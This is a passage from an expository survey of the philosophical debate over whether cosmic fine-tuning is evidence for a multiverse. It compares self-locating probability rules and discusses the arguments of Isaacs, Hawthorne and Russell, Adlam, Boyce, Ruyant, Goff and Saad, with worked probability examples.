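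Their other example is a God who does not much care how many universes there are but insists that at least one contain life. A solitary universe would then be certain to have life, while any given member of a large multiverse might well lack it. The first step in the proof of Theorem 1 fails here, because there being exactly one inhabited universe is no longer more likely with two universes than with one. "Someone is alive" is certain on both hypotheses and favors neither. Hacking and White also assumed that universes are independent, so they cannot consistently object to separability. But a cosmologist applying the theorems to an actual theory would first have to check how its universes are related.

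Locality fails if what happens in other universes partly determines the content of our experiences. It also fails if a person's evidence is whatever they know and people in a multiverse can learn that they live in one. Isaacs and colleagues think it reasonable to give these possibilities some prior probability, but would be surprised if the right account of multiverses depended on them.

### A prior probability of being someone

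The theorems as stated need no prior for "I am in a black room". One can also assign priors to such claims directly and update them in the ordinary way, by conditioning on one's evidence, but it is hard to say what the priors should be.

Suppose someone draws one of three cards at random, marked Zero, One and Two, and the card determines how many people there will be, each in a black room. Each card has a prior probability of 1/3. The probability that there is exactly one person *and it is me* is much less clear. We would also need a probability that there is exactly one person and it isn't me.

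Isaacs and colleagues allow for the second possibility by adding a *null center* to every world, which represents not being an agent. They stay neutral on whether this would mean not existing, or existing as something without thoughts or a location. Each of the three rules then becomes a way of dividing a world's probability among its agents and the null center.

Under Self-Sampling, the agents in a world share all of its probability, and the null center gets some only if there are no agents. So the single occupant of One gets 1/3, and each occupant of Two gets 1/6. If you learn that you are in a black room, One and Two are equally likely. Under Self-Indication, every agent gets the same fraction of their world's probability, which is one divided by the largest population of any world. Here that fraction is 1/2. The occupant of One gets 1/6, and the null center gets the other 1/6. Each occupant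 of Two again gets 1/6, which leaves nothing for the null center. Learning that you are in a black room now makes Two twice as likely as One. Compartmentalized Conditionalization agrees with Self-Sampling in this example because everyone has the same evidence.

Both theorems carry over. The Agents assumption now holds automatically, because anyone with evidence is an agent. The prior, rather than an evidential posterior, must give matching people in evidentially equivalent worlds the same probability of being me, given their world. White's view violates this condition for the same reason as before.

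### Infinitely many universes

The theorems compare one universe with n universes, where n is finite. They do not settle the case of an infinite multiverse, even though the factor in Theorem 2 levels off at 1/p as n grows. Many cosmological theories describe infinite worlds, and two of the three rules stop giving definite answers in such worlds. Self-Indication multiplies a world's prior by an infinite number of live centers. Self-Sampling uses the share of centers that are live, and in an infinite collection that share depends on the order in which you count. Suppose infinitely many people are in black rooms and infinitely many are in white rooms. If you count one of each in turn, half are in black rooms. If you count two people in white rooms for every one in a black room, a third are in black rooms, though both methods count everyone.

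A *measure* is a way of fixing such proportions, and cosmologists have not agreed on one. Isaacs and colleagues say this measure problem is in effect the problem of finding the right account of self-locating evidence for infinite worlds. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026) point out in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes* that the choice of measure can determine whether a theory implies that most observers are Boltzmann brains, which form briefly by random fluctuation, complete with false memories. They set the measure problem aside and expect their method to extend to infinite worlds once somebody solves it.

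### Doubts about self-locating probabilities

Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, thinks the problem already arises in finite worlds. A finite world has a way of counting that feels natural, but Adlam thinks this doesn't oblige anyone to use it.

Adlam's argument is about uncertainty over who one is *within a single world*. If you wake without an alarm and wonder what time it is, you are wondering how long a certain body slept, and facts about sleep are relevant to the answer. In an example from Adlam's *Questioning Self-Location*, seven duplicates replace you while you sleep, each with hair dyed a different color of the rainbow, and each wakes up not knowing its color. You could know every physical fact about the experiment and still not know which color you have, because no process placed *you* in one of the seven bodies. Adlam argues that any consistent way of dividing your confidence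 among the seven is then as rational as any other.

One of Adlam's arguments concerns betting. Five copies of a person are assigned the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 and given food in proportion to their numbers, so they wake with very different body masses. Each must bet on their own number, and because they are mentally identical, they will all bet the same way. To maximize their total winnings, they should bet on 1, which is right for two of the five. If they weight each copy's winnings by body mass, they should bet on 10. Adlam concludes that in such cases the "right" probabilities only express how much one cares about each copy. This seems more convincing for bets than for beliefs, since caring more about the heaviest copy is hardly a reason to think one is heavy.

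Another argument concerns what justifies treating possibilities as equally likely. When someone drops a needle on floorboards, it makes sense to treat all angles as equally likely as long as the person isn't aiming at the cracks. A fact about how the needle falls justifies the assumption. In the case of the duplicates, there is no comparable fact about how you came to be one of them.

Azhar and colleagues defend the opposite view. According to their Principle of Self-Locating Indifference, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers, at particular moments, who share your beliefs about yourself and your surroundings. They deny that this requires an actual random process. In their example, five clones replace a sleeping person. Each clone has a creation number, from 1 to 5 in order of manufacture, and a second number from a fair shuffle, but knows neither. Azhar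 and colleagues imagine repeating the experiment a hundred times on every clone, with bets that cost $1 if wrong and pay $10 if right. In the end, 99.77% of the clones make money, whether they bet on the shuffled numbers or the creation numbers. A clone who saw both records without labels could not tell which one was for the shuffled numbers.

Adlam could reply that the shuffle might have come out differently, whereas the order of manufacture is the same in every run, and that counting winners already assumes that each clone matters equally. The two sides agree on how many clones win but disagree about whether any particular clone should base its beliefs on that number. The cloning case is still a difficulty for Adlam, because it is hard to see why a clone should be confident about a number assigned by the shuffle and have no view about one assigned by order of manufacture.

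Indifference also has the awkward consequence that if most observers with your evidence are Boltzmann brains, you probably are one. Azhar and colleagues respond that theories with this implication are useless for science, even if we cannot show that they are false. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, a draft that Hawthorne co-wrote, consider replacing indifference with a bias against being such a brain. They find that this helps against skepticism but leads to puzzles about how beliefs should follow known chances. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) extends doubts like Adlam's to the cosmological multiverse and concludes that there is probably no way to derive rationally compelling probabilities there either.

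Such skepticism does limited damage to the theorems, because neither assumes that people in the same world deserve equal probability. Adlam also recommends a method such as Compartmentalized Conditionalization to keep arbitrary choices about who one is from affecting one's beliefs about what the world contains. Under that rule, even a book of gibberish strongly supports a multiverse. A thoroughgoing skeptic who allowed *any* consistent prior over agents and null centers would help White more. White's prior would then be permissible, but so would those of Isaacs and colleagues, and nobody would be committing a fallacy.

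Accepting indifference doesn't settle the matter either. Azhar and colleagues weight the possible universes *within* a theory by how many observers like us they contain, but they don't favor one theory over another just because it has more observers. Their method would favor large numbers of universes, as Self-Indication does, if a single theory left the number to chance, but it would give the larger population no such advantage if one universe and many universes were rival theories. They leave the question of whether fine-tuning is evidence for a multiverse to future research.

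## Whether our universe's existence is evidence or background knowledge

The theorems measure confirmation from an ur-prior that assumes nothing, not even that our universe exists. In *Fine Tuning Indexical Evidence*, an undated draft that cites work from 2023, the philosopher Kenneth Boyce replies to Isaacs and colleagues that in a fine-tuning argument we should take "this universe exists" as given, and ask only what we learn when we add that it permits life. On this reading, White denied only that our universe's fitness for life supports a multiverse, and left open whether its existence does.

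### Holder's hundred universes

Boyce takes this reading from an earlier exchange. In *Fine-tuning, multiple universes and theism* (2002), Holder rejects the fallacy charge but prefers design to many universes because design is simpler. Holder's model has a hundred possible universes, and ours is one of the ten that permit life. If all hundred exist, ours certainly does. If only one exists, the chance that it is ours is 1/100. The existence of our universe therefore favors the multiverse by a factor of 100.

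In *Probabilistic Arguments for Multiple Universes*, Draper, Draper and Pust (2007) point out that the factor would still be 100 if all hundred universes permitted life. They call this a cosmological argument, since its evidence is that our universe exists. They say White had good reason to treat that fact as background knowledge, because he was assessing a fine-tuning argument.

Draper and colleagues also think the argument fails if I already know that I exist in some universe or other. The existence of our universe, universe 1, favors the multiverse by a factor of 100, but I also know that universe 1 is *mine*. If all hundred universes exist and I could be in any of them, the chance that I am in universe 1 is 1/100, whereas if it is the only universe, I am certain to be in it, so the two factors cancel. Draper and colleagues suspect that any real support for a multiverse here comes from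 my own existence.

Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell use an example by Neil Manson and Michael Thrush to show how much can depend on what we already know. An oracle who knows every uranium atom by name watches a sample for an hour, then reports that exactly one atom decayed and that it was Fred. This is strong evidence that the sample contains many atoms, because Fred was more likely to be in a large sample than in a small one. But if we had already known that Fred was in the sample, and the oracle told us only that Fred decayed, we would learn nothing about the number of atoms. Boyce in effect treats our universe as an atom that we already knew was in the sample.

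### Una and Dua

Boyce's main example has two possible rooms, and a separate coin toss decides whether each exists. Una is asleep in Room 1 if it exists, and Dua is asleep in Room 2 if it exists. Someone rolls two dice for each sleeper who exists and wakes her only on a double six. Jane wakes up knowing all this, but not whether she is Una or Dua. The rooms stand for universes, and waking stands for life.

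Boyce handles statements about "this room" by using what are in effect the centers of the three rules. At a center where Una is awake, "this room exists" means that Room 1 exists, and at a center where Dua is awake, it means that Room 2 exists. The statement's probability is an average of its probabilities at all the centers. Simple Averaging, which gives every center equal weight, generalizes Self-Indication. Other weights give versions of Self-Sampling and Compartmentalized Conditionalization.

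At the start, the probability of two rooms is 1/4, because both coins must land heads. If Jane takes it as given that her room exists, one coin has landed heads, and the probability that the other did too is 1/2. It stays at 1/2 if she adds that she is awake in this room, since her dice do not depend on the other coin. This is the result Boyce wants. Given that the room exists, the double six is no evidence of a second room, for the reason Hacking and White gave.

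Jane has further evidence, which she can express as "I am in this context". Boyce needs it to handle a case like the "beta" example. Two rooms each have a light that comes on if the room's own coin lands heads, and "Alpha" names Room 1 if Room 1 is lit and Room 2 otherwise. You should be 3/4 confident that Alpha is lit, but averaging gives only 1/2 until you add "I am in this context". Boyce accepts that Jane's confidence should likewise depend on this fuller evidence, and the rules give different answers when it is included.

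| What Jane takes into account | Two rooms, Simple Averaging | Two rooms, the other two rules |
|---|---|---|
| Only the set-up | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| This room exists | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| This room exists and I am awake in it | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| I am in this context | 1/2 | 71/143 (about 0.497) |
| I am in this context, if every sleeper is sure to wake | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Under the other two rules, the last step counts slightly against a second room. Boyce compares this to the Doomsday argument, because Jane might have occupied more centers if there are two rooms. Fine-tuning can only weaken this effect, so Boyce concludes that there may be a good cosmological argument for a multiverse but probably not a good fine-tuning argument. Boyce still defended the objection in a December 2025 physics conference talk, *Fine-Tuning is Not Evidence for a Multiverse*.

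### The same total, divided differently

Boyce's figures agree with those of Isaacs and colleagues. The prior probabilities of two rooms and of exactly one are 1/4 and 1/2, so the odds of two rooms to one start at 1 to 2. Self-Sampling multiplies each prior by the probability that anyone wakes. That probability is 1 − (35/36)^2, or 71/1296, with two rooms and 1/36, or 36/1296, with one. The odds become 71 to 72, which gives Boyce's probability of 71/143 for two rooms. This is an increase by a factor of 71/36, or about 1.97, which matches Isaacs and colleagues' formula for Self-Sampling with n = 2 and p = 1/36. Under Self-Indication the odds go from 1 to 2 to even, a factor of 2, which is again the number of universes.

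So both sides agree on how confident Jane should be, but disagree about which part of her evidence accounts for that confidence. Boyce splits the factor of 71/36 into 2 for the existence of the room and 71/72 for everything else. If every sleeper were sure to wake, the two factors would be 2 and 1/2, which cancel.

Fine-tuning therefore nearly doubles the second factor. The difference grows with the number of universes. Suppose that a multiverse consists of n universes drawn at random from a fixed pool of possible ones. The existence of ours then contributes a factor of n, and under Self-Sampling the rest of the evidence contributes

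(1 − (1 − p)^n) / (np)

With a million universes and a one-in-a-billion chance of life in each, this second factor is about 0.9995. If every universe had life, the factor would be one in a million, and the multiverse would get no support overall. Under Self-Sampling, then, the whole case for a multiverse depends on fine-tuning, so it is reasonable to call it a fine-tuning argument, even though Boyce can describe fine-tuning as merely weakening an effect that counts against a multiverse. Under Self-Indication, Boyce is right that fine-tuning adds nothing, as Isaacs and colleagues had already said.

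Boyce's reading makes the objection more defensible but much weaker. Seeing the double six should not make Hacking's gambler more confident that there have been many rolls. But Jane's odds on a second room start at 1 to 2 and should rise to almost even, so she is right to become more confident that there is one.

### Can existence be taken as given without being counted?

Jane can take her room's existence as given and ask what her waking adds. But she must then start from 1/2, the probability of two rooms given that hers exists. Starting from 1/4 would leave out part of her evidence.

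Ruyant (2024) points out in *Indexicality, Bayesian background and self-location in fine-tuning arguments for the multiverse* that if we calculate carefully, the final probability is the same however we divide our knowledge into background and evidence. The mistake is to put into the background something that one hypothesis made more likely, and then still treat the two hypotheses as equally likely. Ruyant's example is a study of whether smoking causes lung cancer, which recruits its patients in a hospital and finds that half of them smoke. The researchers should not treat this as mere background, because there will be more smokers in the hospital if smoking causes cancer. Likewise, if the number of universes affects how likely ours is to exist, then its existence is evidence.

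Ruyant also answers the complaint that fine-tuning would then have no role. Printing more lottery tickets makes it more likely that some ticket wins, without improving any one ticket's chances. Each ticket's low chance of winning still matters when we infer the number of tickets from a win.

Draper and colleagues give a reason for the opposite view, at least about one's own existence. They argue that no rational person can doubt that they exist, so if probability means rational degree of belief, "I exist" has a probability of 1 on every hypothesis and cannot support any of them. In one of their examples, God draws a random number from 0 to 100 and puts a black ball in a box if it is 0 or 1, and a white ball otherwise. The probability of white is 99/101. God then tells me that I would never have existed if the number had been 0, which raises the probability to 99/100. My existence seems to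 be the evidence here, but Draper and colleagues reply that I already knew I existed, and that I learned which number would have prevented it. They don't claim to have shown that one's existence can never be evidence.

Isaacs and colleagues avoid this problem because an ur-prior need not be anyone's degree of belief. Boyce cannot use this defense, because Boyce also uses probabilities that leave open whether there are any conscious beings. The remaining point is that we are asking about fine-tuning, not existence. This is a good reason to ask the narrower question, but it does not show that counting all one's evidence is a fallacy.

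Simon Friederich treats even more as background knowledge. In a 2019 argument, Friederich takes it as given that our universe contains life and treats the discovery that life requires fine-tuning as the new evidence, which matches the order in which people learned these things. On Saad's reading, in *Fine-Tuning Should Make Us More Confident that Other Universes Exist*, fine-tuning erodes a predictive advantage that the single-universe hypothesis would otherwise have. Ruyant objects that the multiverse hypothesis does not by itself affect how likely it is that life requires fine-tuning. To get a probability, one has to go back to how likely life is under each hypothesis, which is where the usual argument starts.

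Ruyant rejects the this-universe objection but has other doubts about the multiverse inference. The single-universe hypothesis does not try to explain the constants, and physicists may yet find a single-universe theory that does. If so, showing that a multiverse is more probable than a hypothesis with no explanation would show little. Ruyant also describes a rule that gives a multiverse no support, which combines Self-Indication within each theory with Compartmentalized Conditionalization between theories. The idea behind it is that if a theory is true, we occupy exactly one place among all the possibilities it allows. By Theorem 1, such a rule cannot produce evidential posteriors in the simple model of independent universes. Ruyant presents it as a metaphysical view that nobody has to accept without further argument.

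### Goff's case of the dice-rolling doctor

Goff (2024), in *Is the fine-tuning evidence for a multiverse?*, defends the fallacy charge. Some people had objected to Goff that White's sleepers exist before anyone rolls the dice, whereas we did not exist before our universe. Goff therefore imagines Jane, who was conceived by IVF and discovers that her doctor fertilized the egg only because two dice came up double six. Jane concludes that many other doctors must have rolled dice too. Goff thinks this is clearly a mistake, since other doctors' dice had no effect on hers. She could reasonably infer that her own doctor rolled many times for the same egg, but that would correspond to our universe having had many chances at the right constants, which is not what the multiverse hypothesis says.

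The three rules give Jane's inference more support. If a thousand doctors had done this instead of one, there would be about a thousand times as many people with such a history, in a population of almost the same size. Given evidence as detailed as a real person's, all three rules therefore favor a thousand doctors over one by a factor of roughly a thousand. A thousand such doctors were extremely improbable to begin with, so this result is less strange than it sounds. But the double six makes almost no difference, since the factor would be about the same if the doctors had fertilized the eggs on any even roll. So Goff's case, like Boyce's, suggests that the improbability of the roll doesn't support the inference, but it does not show that Jane's origin is no evidence.

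Goff also criticizes the reply that our universe could not have existed with different constants. If that were so, more universes would make it more likely that ours exists. Goff argues that the reply does not fit the multiverse physicists discuss most, which combines string theory with eternal inflation, a process that keeps producing new universes. On that theory, he says, our universe could have had different constants.

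Someone could still say that more universes give ours, whatever its constants, a better chance of existing. Goff answers that there are infinitely many possible universes, so the chance that ours is among any finite number is 1/∞, and extra universes do not raise it. But if n universes come from a finite pool of N, the chance that ours is among them is n/N, which is n times the chance for a single universe. This holds however large the pool is, and Goff gives no reason why the ratio should drop to 1 when the pool is infinite. He acknowledges that critics have raised a similar problem for fine-tuning itself, since any finite range of values also has a chance of 1/∞ within an infinite range.

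### A designer

Boyce and Swenson, in *The Fine-Tuning Argument Against the Multiverse*, argue that if Hacking and White are right, fine-tuning tends to favor a single universe. Their argument again takes the existence of this universe as given. If nobody designed it, its chance of permitting life does not depend on how many others there are. But if some agent or principle, like the God in the earlier example, ensures only that life can exist somewhere, this universe is more likely to permit life if it is the only one. Since the first possibility is neutral and the second favors a single universe, life here seems to count against a multiverse on average.

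Boyce and Swenson allow that a multiverse might itself be evidence of a designer, in which case life in this universe could favor many universes after all. They also grant that the bare existence of our universe may support a multiverse.

That concession could remove the whole effect. Suppose that a designer makes exactly one universe fit for life, chosen at random. If there are ten universes, ours has a 1/10 chance of being the one chosen, so life here favors a single universe by a factor of 10. But if the ten came at random from a pool of possible universes, the existence of ours favors ten universes by the same factor. The two factors cancel, as expected when life somewhere is guaranteed on both hypotheses.

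### Uncertainty about the objection

Saad thinks we can decide whether fine-tuning gives us reason to believe in other universes without settling whether the this-universe objection succeeds. Experts have disagreed about the objection for decades, and its defenders would have to be certain that every published reply fails. Saad argues that nobody should be that certain, and that the remaining doubt is enough for fine-tuning to give *us* some reason to believe in other universes, even if it would give an ideal reasoner none.

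In Saad's dice case, one fair coin decides whether there are one or two rollers, and a second decides the rule for waking you. Under the first rule, you wake only if a particular roller gets a double six, which is how White thinks our situation works. Under the second, you wake if any roller does. With one roller, your chance of waking is 1/36, or about 2.8%, under either rule. With two, it is about 2.8% under the first rule and 5.5% under the second, which averages to about 4.1%. So waking multiplies the odds that there are two rollers by about 1.5.

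By the same arithmetic, if the chance of life in a universe is one in a billion and the multiverse is large enough, a 1% chance that the objection fails would be enough to favor the multiverse by a factor of about ten million. Waking also raises the probability that the second coin landed the favorable way from 50% to about 60%. If doubt about a philosophical argument worked like doubt about a coin, being alive would be evidence that Hacking and White are wrong. But their mistake, if they made one, was in their reasoning, and it is hard to see how being alive could be evidence of that.

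Saad's more elaborate case partly meets Boyce's demand, because you already know that you are awake when you learn that waking required a double six. It also allows a 20% chance that you wake only if *every* roller succeeds, which represents the possibility that fine-tuning counts against a multiverse. Learning about the double six still multiplies the odds on two rollers by about 1.18. This result depends on giving twice as much weight to the possibility that fine-tuning supports a multiverse as to the possibility that it counts against one. Saad defends this weighting by saying that the literature contains almost no argument for the second possibility. Boyce and Swenson offer one, but it relies on a designer hypothesis, and Saad assumes that such hypotheses are too improbable to change the result.
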